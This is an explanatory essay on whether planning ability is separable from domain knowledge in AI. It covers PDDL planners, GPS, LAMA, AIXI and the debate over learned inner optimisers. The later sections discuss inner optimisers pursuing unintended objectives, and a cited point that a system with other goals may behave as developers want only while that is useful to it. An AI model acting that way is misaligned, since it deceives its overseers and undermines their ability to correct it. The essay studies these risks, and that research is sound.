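# Is general-purpose planning ability separable from domain competence in AI systems?

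## What it would mean for planning to be separate from knowledge of a domain

In artificial intelligence, planning means choosing a sequence of actions for its expected results. A domain is a kind of situation with its own objects, actions and rules, such as chess, logistics or software. Domain competence is the ability to do well in one domain, through any mix of facts, habits and calculation. A chess grandmaster has great domain competence and also plans. It is much less clear whether the grandmaster's planning is a separate ability that could also be used on a delivery schedule, or consists mostly of knowledge about chess. AI researchers have faced the same question about their programs since the 1950s. It also bears on some well-known arguments about AI risk, which involve a system able to pursue almost any goal in almost any setting.

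A general-purpose planner is a single mechanism that takes many domains and goals as input and returns plans. Every planner needs some domain knowledge. Ghallab, Nau and Traverso describe planning as choosing and organising actions for some purpose, and point out that this requires the ability to predict what actions will do in different states. The predictions come from a domain model, a description of what each action requires and what it changes, which a person may write or a system may learn. The dispute is over whether the mechanism that uses the domain model is distinct from the model and from everything else the system knows about the domain.

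Much of the recent evidence concerns language models, neural networks trained on a huge body of text to predict what comes next. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out long intermediate reasoning before it answers. Developers usually do this with reinforcement learning, in which the model tries things and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. A harness is the software around a model that handles its memory, tools and repeated calls.

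### A delivery problem with twelve states

A planning problem might involve one truck, one package and three cities (Lyon, Paris and London), with a road between every pair of cities. The truck can be in any city, and the package can be in any city or inside the truck, which gives 3 × 4 = 12 possible states. The truck starts in Lyon and the package in Paris. The goal is to have the package in London and the truck back in Lyon.

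The domain has three kinds of action: drive, load and unload. In PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which is the standard notation for giving a planner its domain and task, the action of loading looks like this:

```
(:action load
  :parameters (?p - package ?t - truck ?c - city)
  :precondition (and (at ?t ?c) (at ?p ?c))
  :effect (and (in ?p ?t) (not (at ?p ?c))))
```

The question marks introduce variables. The precondition requires the truck and the package to be in the same city. The effect puts the package in the truck and removes it from the city, and anything the effect leaves out stays as it was. In the starting state the truck can't load, because it is in Lyon and the package is in Paris. The shortest plan has five steps:

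1. Drive from Lyon to Paris.
2. Load the package.
3. Drive from Paris to London.
4. Unload the package.
5. Drive from London to Lyon.

Checking the plan is mechanical, and *AI Planning* (Hendler, Tate and Drummond, 1990) describes the procedure. The checker starts from the initial state and takes each action in order, confirming that its preconditions hold and then applying its effects. If the goal is true at the end, the plan is a solution.

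Finding a plan is the hard part, because the number of states grows exponentially with the number of packages. With one truck that can hold any number of packages, *c* cities and *p* packages, there are *c* × (*c* + 1)^*p* states. Twenty packages and ten cities give 10 × 11^20, or about 6.7 × 10^21. At a billion states a second, a computer would need more than 200,000 years to examine them all. Yet the domain model is no larger, because the same three action definitions cover both problems. Only the list of cities and packages is longer.

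The rules of a domain therefore don't specify where a planner should look. According to the original PDDL manual, *PDDL* by Ghallab, Howe and colleagues (1998), the notation expresses only the "physics" of a domain, while most planners also need "advice" about which actions to use for which goals. The manual's committee deliberately left advice out so that planners with different methods could compete on the same problems. A heuristic is a quick estimate or rule that a planner uses to choose which options to try first.

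A planner can solve any version of the twenty-package delivery problem without search by fetching the packages one at a time and dropping each where it belongs. This takes at most four actions per package plus a drive home, so at most 81 actions in total. The plan will usually be longer than necessary, but finding the shortest one can be much harder. This method depends on knowledge about deliveries that is no use in chess. Hendler and colleagues classify planners by whether they depend on such knowledge. A domain-dependent planner relies on heuristics specific to its domain, while the designers of a domain-independent planner expect its notation and algorithms to work across a reasonably large variety of domains. Much of the argument over general-purpose planning is about whether a planner's guidance comes from experience of the domain or from a procedure that can extract it from any domain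 model.

### Five senses of "separable"

People who call planning separable from domain competence, or deny it, can mean at least five things.

In one sense, planning is separate from domain knowledge if somebody built the two as separate components, which is separability by design. PDDL planners are the clear case. *Writing Planning Domains and Problems in PDDL* explains that a definition has a domain part and a problem part, and that most planners require them to be in separate files. For a delivery task, the domain file might describe trucks and the problem file might list Lyon as a destination. The planner is a separate program that has no information about either until it reads the files. This arrangement goes back to the General Problem Solver of the 1950s.

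The boundary is harder to draw with language models. An engineer can write a harness that prompts the model for a plan, stores it and calls the model again for each step, in which case the harness does some of the planning. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* notes that testing an agent means testing the model and the harness together. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) adds that the same model can behave very differently with different prompts, tools, memory and execution loops. A good score for the whole agent therefore doesn't show which part did the planning.

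Separability by transfer concerns behaviour. Planning is separable in this sense if the skill also works in domains that are unfamiliar to the system. A person who had learned to plan deliveries would then do better than a novice at planning a hospital's operating schedule, once someone had explained the rules. This test depends on how unfamiliar the new domain is. Moving the delivery truck from France to Brazil would not test transfer, because it changes only the names of the cities and the planning problem stays the same.

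If planning and domain competence are two abilities, they should be able to vary independently, so that some people or models know a domain well but plan badly in it, while others do the reverse. But the two may rise together even if they are separate, because larger models with more training may improve at both. A strong correlation between planning scores and domain scores would then be consistent with either one ability or two.

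An experimenter can also test separability by trying to train or remove one ability without the other. Success would produce a dissociation, in which one ability is impaired or absent while the other is intact. Dissociations are not all equally informative, because a planner needs a domain model. A system that loses everything it knows about trucks will fail to plan deliveries, even if its planning machinery is untouched and would work on a fresh description of the rules. A loss of planning that spares knowledge is much stronger evidence that the two are separable.

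The most demanding sense is separability by mechanism, in which the same internal process serves many goals. A system with such a process is retargetable, meaning that changing only the goal input makes it pursue a different goal. *A generative spiking neural-network model of goal-directed behaviour and one-step planning* explains why this could work. A model of how the world responds to actions contains no goal, so an agent can use it to plan for a goal it has never pursued.

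To look for such a process, researchers have to examine the system's internals. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave the open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B a text map of a grid and had it walk to a goal square. They then used probes, small classifiers that try to read information from a network's internal activity, and recovered a coarse map of the grid and several of the model's upcoming moves. The network therefore contains information about the plan, but this doesn't establish whether one process would produce the plans for many different goals. To test that, researchers would need to change the goal inside the network and see whether the behaviour changes to match.

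### Why a system can pass one test and fail another

The twelve-state problem is small enough to memorise. A table with 144 entries could list the best next action for every pairing of the 12 possible starting states with the 12 possible end states. A system that contained only this table would deliver the package flawlessly. It would even look retargetable, since a new goal would simply send it to another row. But if the road between Paris and London closed, the table would still send the truck that way, while a planner that read the new rules would go through Lyon.

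This kind of stored planning is amortised, meaning that the system did the computation during training and now reuses the result. Real cases are rarely as pure as the table, but the behaviour in them also looks like planning until someone changes a condition that the stored result depends on.

*Flexible route planning and rapid structure learning by mice in complex environments* (Pereira, Godinho and colleagues, 2026) describes outcome devaluation, a test that animal psychologists use for planning. An animal learns to press a lever for food pellets. The experimenters then pair the pellets with illness, or let the animal eat its fill of them, and return it to the lever, which no longer delivers pellets. If the animal was pressing because it predicted pellets, it should now press less. After moderate training, animals do press less. After extensive training they may keep pressing anyway, and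 the usual explanation is that habit, rather than prediction, now controls the pressing. The same animal could therefore pass the test one month and fail it the next without losing any knowledge of levers or food.

Pereira and colleagues also warn that animals with long practice on a task can learn to recognise its few configurations and respond to each from habit, which closely mimics planning. Their own experiment makes this difficult. Mice ran on a six-by-six grid of towers joined by removable walkways, and a light marked a new, randomly chosen goal tower on every trial. The researchers used a computer to pick some of the layouts so that the shortest route often began by leading away from the goal. On the last layout, the mice favoured the shortest route from the first day, even at junctions where the straight-line direction was wrong, which memorised routes can't explain. But these mice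 had already spent weeks on other layouts of the same apparatus, so the result is evidence about planning in new mazes and much weaker evidence about planning in new domains.

The grid-walking model of Arghal and colleagues has a similarly mixed record. Rotating the grid, reflecting it, or swapping the start and the goal did not significantly change its performance, as one would hope of a planner that uses the structure of the problem. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its moves off the best route were towards the key. A planner working strictly from the rules would ignore a key that opens nothing, so some of the model's success with the door may have come from a habit of going to keys.

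### Ability, goal and disposition

A program that solves the truck problem has planning ability, but that doesn't mean it has a goal of its own. Its goal is a line in an input file, and it stops once it has returned the five steps, whether or not the package ever leaves Paris. It also has no disposition to act, meaning a tendency to use its ability to pursue a goal. Conversely, a toddler who wants the biscuits on the top shelf has a goal and a strong disposition to act on it, but very little planning ability.

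Disposition is measurable, at least for goals that a user supplies. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and score it like this:

$$\text{GD} = \frac{\text{actual score} - \text{random score}}{\text{score with full use of the relevant abilities} - \text{random score}}$$

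Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. Random choices would average 15 cm, the model's abilities would allow 18 cm, and it builds 16.5 cm. Its goal-directedness is its improvement over random choices divided by the improvement its abilities would allow, which is 1.5 / 3, or 0.5. A model with weak abilities still scores 1 if it uses them fully. To find out what a model's abilities would allow, the researchers tested it on each part of the task separately, such as estimating the height of one block from noisy measurements. They then simulated how well the whole task would go if the model did each part as well as it had in those tests.

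Most of the models tested in spring 2025 did not make full use of their abilities. Every model took fewer measurements of each block when measuring was a step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block more than once, but it measured each one only once and built a poor tower. Telling a model to "really go for it" narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

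This way of separating ability from disposition assumes that the model can see how the parts fit together. If it can't, a low score could reflect weak planning rather than a lack of effort. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They read the logs and found that the models nearly always had the right approach, but on three of the four tasks some models needed a nudge before they reliably treated their first arrangement as something they could improve. Looking for a better arrangement is itself part of planning, so the formula doesn't cleanly separate ability from disposition.

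The method also covers only the goal in the prompt. A system's own goals are harder to establish from its behaviour. Arghal and colleagues point out that a system may fail consistently because it lacks the capability, whatever its goal, and that a system with quite different goals may behave exactly as its developers want as long as that is useful to it.

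## The case that one planner can serve every domain

The classical position is that solving a problem takes the same kinds of steps whatever the problem is about, so a programmer can write those steps once and supply the facts about each domain as data. McCarthy (1986), in *Generality in Artificial Intelligence*, recalls that he and Patrick Hayes had divided the AI problem into two halves. The epistemological half is complete when the available facts imply that a certain strategy would achieve the goal. The heuristic half is the search for that strategy. In these terms, a general-purpose planner solves the heuristic half for any set of facts in the right format.

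### Means-ends analysis in the General Problem Solver

Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw built the first program on this plan, the General Problem Solver (GPS). Their earlier program, the Logic Theorist, proved a theorem from *Principia Mathematica* in 1956, but all of its methods and knowledge were specific to propositional logic. *In Pursuit of Mind* (Laird and Rosenbloom, 1992), a history of Newell's research, describes how the three researchers compared the Logic Theorist with people who thought aloud while working on logic problems. The people were more goal-directed, and tended to choose steps by how much each would help turn what they had into what they wanted. Work on GPS, which used the same strategy, began in 1957, and Newell and Simon's *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program* is dated 30 December 1958.

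The strategy, means-ends analysis, works like this:

1. Compare the current state with the goal and find the differences.
2. Take the most important difference and choose an operator (a type of action) that would reduce it, even if the operator can't be used yet.
3. If the operator's preconditions hold, apply it. If they don't, make them a new goal and go back to step 1.
4. Return to the original goal and repeat until no differences remain.

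Laird and Rosenbloom's example is a person in Pittsburgh who wants to reach an office in Menlo Park, California. The most important difference is a distance of more than 2,000 miles, and a flight is the operator that best reduces it. But the traveller isn't at the airport and has no ticket, so reaching the airport and buying a ticket become subgoals. The same four steps apply to each.

In the delivery problem, the truck starts in Lyon and must finish there, so the only difference at first is that the package is in Paris instead of London. Unloading it in London would remove that difference, but this requires the package to be in the truck and the truck to be in London. If the program works on getting the package into the truck first, it drives to Paris, because loading requires the truck to be there, then loads, drives to London and unloads. The truck is now away from Lyon, which is a new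 difference, and driving back removes it. This plan has five steps and is the shortest. If the program had worked on getting the truck to London first, it would have driven there empty, gone to Paris for the package and returned to London, which brings the full plan to six steps.

The order in which the program handles differences therefore matters, but means-ends analysis does not supply it. In GPS, people supplied this kind of guidance along with the problem. They also provided a "table of connections", which listed the operators relevant to each kind of difference. For deliveries, the table might link "package in the wrong city" to loading and unloading.

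Newell later called GPS "the first program to have pretensions to generality", because it kept its problem-solving method separate from the description of any particular task. The book *GPS* (Ernst and Newell, 1969) reports the fullest test of that generality, in which the program was applied to eleven kinds of task, including the Tower of Hanoi, symbolic integration, sentence parsing and the missionaries and cannibals puzzle. No earlier program had used one method on such varied tasks.

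The tasks were mostly small puzzles and exercises, and the aim was to widen GPS's range more than to make it strong at any one task. This breadth put conflicting demands on the format for describing problems, which had to be flexible enough to express eleven very different tasks yet regular enough for a single set of procedures to find differences and match operators to them. A program written only for integration can use a format that suits integration. On larger problems, the number of possible sequences of steps grew too fast for GPS to search, and its method did little to narrow the search. Newell observed that its subroutines had no information about the wider context and would dig themselves into "a deeper and deeper hole".

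McCarthy credited GPS as the first system to separate goals and subgoals from the domain, but judged it unsuccessful as a general problem solver. GPS treated problems as transforming one expression into another by fixed rules. McCarthy thought that problems don't generally take that form, and that most of the knowledge people use to achieve goals is not easy to write as such rules.

Someone also had to decide how to describe each problem, and a good description can make a problem much easier to solve. Laird and Rosenbloom discuss the puzzle DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, in which each letter stands for a different digit and D is 5. In the simplest formulation, the solver assigns digits to letters and checks the columns. A richer one also tracks the carries between columns and whether each digit is odd or even. In the last column, 5 + 5 makes T equal to 0 with a carry of 1. The next column then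 adds L + L + 1 to get R, so R must be odd, and a solver with the richer formulation never has to try an even digit for it. The search method may be the same in both cases, but the person who added carries and parity used knowledge of arithmetic to make the problem easier. GPS did not address how to find such a formulation, though Newell returned to the issue in his later system, Soar.

### From programs to solvers

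The planning researcher Hector Geffner has given the most explicit defence of the classical position since GPS. Geffner (2013), in *Artificial Intelligence*, describes how researchers commonly did AI until the early 1980s. A researcher picked a task, such as understanding stories or analysing circuits, worked out how people do it, and wrote a program that did it the same way. When the program failed on a new story, it was natural to blame missing knowledge. The researcher could always add more, so no failure could refute the theory behind the program.

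According to Geffner, many researchers responded by moving from programs to solvers. A solver automatically computes a solution to any problem that fits a given mathematical model. A planner is a solver for planning problems. In classical planning, the model assumes that the starting state is fully known and that the results of actions are certain. Other models allow for chance or hidden information. The model fixes in advance which problems the solver has to handle. When a solver fails on one of these, the fault lies in its mechanism, whereas a failure of a knowledge-based program usually points to a gap in its knowledge. This helps in studying separability because researchers can test the planning mechanism on its own.

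The difficulty is computational. Geffner (2018), in *Model-free, Model-based, and General Intelligence*, notes that classical planning is PSPACE-complete, which places it among the hardest problems solvable with memory that grows polynomially with problem size. Algorithms guaranteed to find a plan whenever one exists take exponential time in the worst case. But many real problems are far from the worst case because they have structure, such as packages that don't get in each other's way. A program written for deliveries can have this structure built in, while a general planner has to find it in the domain description.

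### Guidance that nobody wrote for trucks

The most successful way to do this is to solve an easier version of the problem and use the answer as a guide. The easier version has to come from an automatic procedure that works for every domain. Planners commonly use the delete relaxation, which removes the negative effects of every action, so once a fact is true in the relaxed problem, it stays true.

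In the delivery problem, the real action of driving from Lyon to Paris puts the truck in Paris and removes it from Lyon. The relaxed action only puts it in Paris, so the truck is then in both cities. The relaxed plan is:

1. Drive from Lyon to Paris. The truck is in Lyon and Paris.
2. Load the package. It is in the truck and also still in Paris.
3. Drive from Paris to London. The truck is in all three cities.
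4. Unload the package in London.

The package is now in London, and the truck is still in Lyon. The relaxed plan has four steps, which gives the planner an estimate of its distance from the goal; the real plan has five. The planner got this estimate by crossing out every "not" in the effects, without anyone writing a rule specific to trucks. The method doesn't depend on the names of the actions, which is one reason researchers later used such planners as a baseline for language models on tasks with meaningless names.

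A planner can repeat the calculation for every state that it considers:

| State | Steps in shortest relaxed plan | Steps in shortest real plan |
|---|---|---|
| Truck in Lyon, package in Paris (start) | 4 | 5 |
| Truck in Paris, package in Paris | 4 | 4 |
| Truck in London, package in Paris | 4 | 5 |
| Truck in Paris, package in truck | 3 | 3 |
| Truck in Lyon, package in truck | 2 | 3 |
| Truck in London, package in truck | 2 | 2 |
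| Truck in London, package in London | 1 | 1 |
| Truck in Lyon, package in London (goal) | 0 | 0 |

The estimates fall as the delivery progresses, but they don't always distinguish a useful move from a wasted one. At the start, the truck can drive to Paris, which is right, or to London, which wastes a step. Both moves lead to an estimate of 4. In the relaxed problem, a truck that starts in London still counts as being there after it drives to Paris for the package, so it needs no return trip. The planner still has to search, and it uses the estimates only to decide where to look first.

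This help matters much more as problems grow. With twenty packages and ten cities, a planner can't examine every state, but the shortest relaxed plan has at most 49 actions, because it loads and unloads each package at most once and drives to each of the other nine cities at most once. Loading a package that has to travel lowers the estimate, and so does unloading it at its destination, so a search that favours low estimates tends to make deliveries.

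The relaxed problem is also quick to solve. As Geffner explains, achieving one goal in it never undoes another, so a plan for two goals can combine a plan for each. Finding the *shortest* relaxed plan is still NP-hard, meaning that no efficient method is known for every case, so planners usually accept any relaxed plan they can find quickly. The relaxed problem may allow a truck to be in three cities at once, and Geffner stresses that it isn't meant to be accurate. It is still useful, and a planner can generate one for any domain described in the standard notation.

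LAMA, described in *The LAMA Planner* (Richter and Westphal, 2014), is an example of a complete planner of this kind. It reads PDDL files, translates them into a more compact form and then searches for a plan. Its search is guided by a version of the relaxed-plan estimate from an earlier planner called FF, and by landmarks, which are facts that must be true at some point in every plan. In the delivery problem, every plan has to put the truck in Paris and the package in the truck at some point. LAMA works out landmarks from the domain description and favours states in which more of them have already been achieved. Once it has a plan, it keeps searching for lower-cost ones until it runs out of time or possibilities.

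In the 2008 International Planning Competition, LAMA won the track for planners that don't have to find the best possible plan, by a margin that surprised its creators. Geffner notes that such competitions include problems the solvers' designers have not seen. Success in them is therefore good evidence for separability by transfer as well as by design. LAMA is also retargetable, since a user only has to edit the goal in the problem file.

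The claim that one planner can serve every domain still needs some qualification. The 2008 competition gave actions different costs, and LAMA's designers adapted the FF estimate to include them. Richter and Westphal later found that LAMA performed significantly worse with the adapted estimate than with the one that ignored costs. The other planners in the competition that considered costs all did worse than a baseline version of FF that ignored them. Designers also learn which general heuristics work by trying them on benchmark domains, which Geffner acknowledges are always limited and biased. A planner that contains no facts about trucks can therefore still owe some of its speed to its designers' experience with problems like deliveries.

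The same planner can also be used for tasks that don't look like planning, such as goal recognition, which means working out what someone is trying to do from their actions. In a method Geffner describes, the planner finds two plans for each possible goal: the shortest that includes the observed actions and the shortest that doesn't. The longer the second plan is relative to the first, the better that goal explains the actions. Suppose an observer sees the truck drive from Lyon to Paris. If the goal is to get the package to London, with no need to return, the shortest plan that includes this drive has four steps and the shortest that avoids it has five. If the goal is just to get the truck to London, the shortest plan with the drive has two steps and the shortest without it has one. Delivering the package is therefore the better explanation for the drive.

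Geffner also writes that the neural networks of 2018 could learn a good heuristic for one problem by training on it, but not a heuristic that was valid for every planning problem. A planner, by contrast, computes its heuristic from the problem's description and needs no training.

### An ideal planner and the knowledge it starts with

PDDL planners need somebody to write down the rules. In 2000 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed an idealised agent, AIXI, that starts without the rules and learns them as it acts. At each step it takes an action and receives an observation and a reward. It has two parts. The first is a weighted mixture of every environment that a computer program could describe:

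$$\xi(e \,\|\, a) = \sum_{\nu} 2^{-K(\nu)}\, \nu(e \,\|\, a)$$

Here *a* is a sequence of actions and *e* is a sequence of observations and rewards. Each ν is a possible environment, and ν(*e* ‖ *a*) is the probability that it produces *e* in response to *a*. K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. Each additional bit halves an environment's weight in the agent's prior, so simpler environments start with more weight. As evidence comes in, environments that gave it low probability lose weight.

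The second part chooses how to act. It looks for the policy π, a rule that gives an action for every possible history, with the highest expected reward:

$$\text{AIXI} = \arg\max_{\pi} V_{\xi}^{\pi}, \qquad V_{\xi}^{\pi} = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\xi}^{\pi}\left[\gamma_1 r_1 + \gamma_2 r_2 + \dots\right]}{\gamma_1 + \gamma_2 + \dots}$$

The *r* terms are rewards between 0 and 1, and the γ terms set how much each moment counts. The expectation averages over the mixture ξ, assuming the agent follows π. No computer could run AIXI, because no program can calculate K for every environment. As a definition, though, AIXI appears to separate planning from knowledge completely. All the knowledge is in ξ, and the maximisation is the same for every domain, including chess and deliveries.

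The split is less helpful than it looks, because the length of a program depends on the programming language. An environment that takes 20 bits to describe in one language may take 2,000 in another. For pure prediction this hardly matters, since changing the language adds at most a fixed number of errors. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proved that AIXI has no such guarantee. Its main construction, the dogmatic prior, can make AIXI follow almost any policy.

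Leike and Hutter begin with an arbitrary policy π that a computer could carry out. They define an environment that behaves just as the ordinary mixture predicts while the agent follows π, but gives a reward of 0 forever after the first deviation, an outcome they call "hell". The new prior gives a weight of 1/2 to the hell environment and ε/2 to the ordinary mixture, for a small ε. While the agent follows π, the two make identical predictions, so no evidence can change their relative weights, and the hell environment's share of their combined weight remains 1/(1 + ε).

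With ε = 0.01, this share is about 99%. Suppose π is to leave the delivery truck parked in Lyon, and the ordinary mixture predicts an average reward of 0.05 for parking and 0.9 for making deliveries. Under the dogmatic prior, the expected reward for parking is still 0.05, but for deliveries it is only about 1% of 0.9, or 0.009, so AIXI leaves the truck parked. It would consider other policies only if the reward it expected from parking fell to about 0.01 or less. AIXI's planning correctly maximises expected reward, but under terrible assumptions.

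Prediction avoids this problem because a predictor sees the right answer whatever it guessed. An agent sees only the results of the actions it takes, so a false belief about an action it avoids can last forever. For finite lifetimes, Leike and Hutter also construct an "indifference prior" that makes every policy look equally good. They conclude that AIXI is a "relative theory" whose merits depend on the language used to define its prior.

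Leike and Hutter concede that the language behind the indifference prior is unnatural, and the dogmatic prior is plainly constructed to cause trouble. But ruling out bad priors requires a standard for good ones, and they report that attempts to identify a language that counts as natural had not succeeded. A more practical solution is to make the agent explore. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that the problem can be alleviated by Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks an environment at random according to its current weights and acts for a time as if that environment were the real one. An agent with the dogmatic prior would eventually try a delivery and find out that hell doesn't follow.

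Exploration is a general method, so this repair makes part of the solution domain-independent, but the agent still needs domain knowledge. In the example, the agent would pick the hell environment about 99 times in 100 and keep parking, so a bad prior could still waste a lot of time. Exploration is also dangerous where some mistakes are permanent. If one of the roads out of Lyon really ended at a cliff, an agent would need to know that before it tried the road.

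### Who supplies the domain model

The classical programs separate the planner from domain knowledge by design, which shows that planning doesn't always have to consist of habits and facts tied to a particular domain. But the planner can work only after someone has supplied a model of the domain, so these programs don't show that a general planner can be useful without domain knowledge.

Writing the model can be most of the difficulty. McCarthy thought the key problem of generality was to find a language for common-sense knowledge that any program could use, and in 1986 he described generality as "almost as unsolved as ever". One obstacle is that rules about the world have endless exceptions. Someone who writes the rule that birds can fly has to exclude penguins, then dead birds, then birds with their feet set in concrete. The loading action in the delivery example has the same weakness,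 because it leaves out locked warehouses, flat tyres and packages too heavy to lift.

A planner can't detect such omissions from the file. If the delivery domain didn't state that driving removes the truck from the city it leaves, the four-step relaxed plan would be a valid solution to the problem as written. A faultless planner could return it and a faultless checker would approve it, even though carrying it out would leave the truck in London.

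## The case that training produces a general planner inside a neural network

Programmers wrote the general planners in GPS and LAMA, but a neural network's algorithm comes from training. Training adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine what it does, until it scores well, and developers often don't know what algorithm results. Some researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, expect sufficiently varied training to produce a general-purpose planner even if developers aren't trying to build one. Planning would then be separable by mechanism in those networks too.

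### Inner optimisers

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) call a system an optimiser if it internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. LAMA and gradient descent are both optimisers in this sense. Gradient descent is the standard training method, which makes many small changes to a network's parameters to reduce its errors. If it produces a network that runs a search of its own, that network is a second optimiser, which Hubinger and colleagues call a "mesa-optimizer", from the Greek for "below". A plainer name is inner optimiser.

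The definition of an optimiser concerns what happens inside a system, so good results alone don't make a system one. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser, because the person who designed it did the searching. The 144-entry table for the delivery problem isn't one either, because whoever computed the entries did the planning.

An inner optimiser's objective can differ from the one its developers used in training. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a network trained to reach the doors in mazes where every door is red. It might learn to look for doors or for red things, and would score equally well either way. In a maze with blue doors, a network that looks for red things would navigate competently to the wrong place.

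An inner optimiser also needn't be a general-purpose planner, since its search might work only for chess and only for winning. But Hubinger and colleagues do expect varied training to favour search. Simple rules are enough to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so a network has no use for search there. When situations are too varied for stored responses, search becomes more attractive, and they capture this in a toy model:

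$$x^* = \arg\max_{x} \left( \frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x \right)$$

*P* is the total optimisation that training can do, measured in bits, where each bit halves the set of behaviours still under consideration. *N* is the number of situations, each of which needs completely different behaviour. The network does *x* bits of optimisation itself in each situation, and training needs *f*(*x*) bits to build a network that can do this. Training divides the remaining *P* − *f*(*x*) bits among all *N* situations, while the network can apply all *x* bits to the one it faces.

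Suppose *P* is 10,000 and *f*(*x*) is *x*². With 10 situations, the best *x* is 5, so search provides 5 bits in each situation and stored responses provide 997.5. With 100 situations, the best *x* is 50, and stored responses provide 75 bits. With 200, training should put all of *P* into search, which then provides 100 bits in each situation, twice what stored responses alone could provide.

The model assumes much of what it is meant to show. The cost *f*(*x*) doesn't depend on *N*, which the paper justifies by saying that optimisation is a general algorithm that looks the same in any environment. If every domain needs its own kind of search, the cost rises with *N* and the advantage shrinks. The advantage also shrinks if the situations overlap, because one stored habit can then serve many of them.

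### Which kind of simplicity training favours

The paper's other main argument is that search is compact. Suppose the route through a maze has 1,000 junctions with three ways to go at each. A list of the correct turns takes about 1,585 bits, and a route twice as long takes twice as many. A program that can search any maze stays the same length however long the route is. If training favours short descriptions, it might produce a network that can solve every maze, even if the network was trained on only one.

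In *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* (2022), the alignment researcher John Wentworth explains why training might favor algorithms that need fewer parameters. Such an algorithm leaves more of the network's parameters free to vary, so more settings of the network implement it and training is more likely to find one of them.

Ivan Vendrov disputes this in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022) because a program's length doesn't reflect how long it takes to run. Programmers like short programs because their own time usually costs more than the computer's, but gradient descent optimizes parameters to make the best use of a fixed amount of computation. Vendrov illustrates this budget as 50 sequential steps, with 100 million multiply-and-add operations per step and 100 kilobytes of working memory. A search would take up computation that could have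 been used for a better policy, so the result may be "a diffuse bundle of heuristics" instead.

Hubinger and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. They expected a penalty on running time to favour precomputed heuristics over search. They also noted that evolution has to specify brains indirectly, through the bottleneck of DNA, which pushes it towards compact designs. Gradient descent has no such bottleneck because it sets every parameter directly.

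Vendrov thinks training favours small parameter values, which isn't the same as favouring short descriptions. In a comment on Wentworth's essay, Vendrov reasoned that if compactness were decisive, engineers should be able to distil a model like GPT-3 into one with 10 to 100 times fewer parameters, but that in practice they managed a factor of about two before performance fell dramatically. Lucius Bushnaq replied that a factor of two is already a lot of freedom, and that the freedom might also lie in combinations of parameters, where engineers couldn't exploit it by deleting individual ones. Bushnaq had some tentative mathematical evidence that the two kinds of simplicity are roughly equivalent, and Vendrov said such a result would be a crux.

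More recent theory uses another measure, the size of a circuit, which is a set of simple logical operations wired together, each of which runs once. In *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation*, Jacot (2025) studied residual networks, in which each layer adds its result to a running total. For functions that are hard enough to approximate, Jacot proved that minimising a certain weighted sum of the parameters nearly minimises the size of the circuit needed to fit the data. The guarantee is loose, since it allows for roughly a million operations when the smallest circuit has 1,000. Jacot also leaves the proof that gradient descent reaches the minimum for future work.

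Jacot doesn't discuss inner search, but the result is relevant to it. A circuit has no loops, so a search that checks a million plans one after another needs a million copies of the checking operations. Jacot notes that small circuits are a poor substitute for short programs when the running time is much greater than the length of the description, as it is in brute-force search. So the theory supports the idea that training prefers simple algorithms, but in a sense of "simple" closer to Vendrov's.

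Vendrov's objection is weaker against reasoning models than it was against the language models of 2022. A reasoning model reads back the reasoning it has written, so it can run the same network thousands of times on one problem. A limit of 50 steps would apply to each word or word fragment it writes, not to the whole answer. Hubinger and colleagues had predicted that the ability to save and recall information would favour inner search, because it lets a network finish longer computations.

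### A search that can take any goal

Wentworth has further arguments, not based on compactness alone, that start from the observation that people can take on almost any job. For example, one of the people who ran the online forum LessWrong had to build a prototype office, find housing for 13 people with two days' notice, ship books abroad by Christmas and moderate online debates. Many of these were one-off tasks, and he did them reasonably well. Wentworth infers that people have some general-purpose ability to search for plans, though they also need to gather information, build models of the world and carry the plans out.

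People search for a plan by starting with whatever is scarce. Someone planning a trip to the grocery store, with a nearly full calendar and shops everywhere, first finds a free hour and then picks a shop near wherever they will be. Finding the free hour first rules out most plans before they have considered any in detail. Many of Wentworth's readers had instead imagined a process that generates complete plans and tests each one, which is far too slow for most problems.

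Dividing a problem into subproblems also saves a lot of work. Suppose a drive from Los Angeles to Seattle involves ten junctions with three roads out of each, which gives 3^10 = 59,049 possible sequences of turns. If the driver knows that the route goes through Sacramento after the fifth junction, each half of the drive has only 3^5 = 243 possible sequences, for a total of 486 to consider.

Each of these subproblems is a search with its own goal. A planner that accepts any start and destination can call itself to get from Los Angeles to Sacramento, much as GPS applied the same four steps to its subgoals. Wentworth expects retargetability mainly because even a network with only one final goal will need to pursue other goals along the way, so it benefits from a search that accepts them.

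Vendrov accepted that recursion strengthens the case for search, but only in recurrent networks, which can feed their results back through the same parameters. The transformers used for language models pass information through a fixed series of layers, so a search component in an early layer can't run again until the model produces its next piece of text. To call itself sooner, the component would need copies in later layers, and training would have to produce each one.

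Efficient search also needs heuristics, which might make a planner specific to one goal. Wentworth answers that a system can generate heuristics automatically by relaxing a problem, as LAMA does, and that heuristics tend to depend more on the environment than on the goal. Problems in the same environment share many of the same constraints. For example, someone with very little free time should look for an open slot first, whether they are planning a holiday or a meeting. In the delivery domain, a table of distances between cities would be useful wherever the packages had to go.

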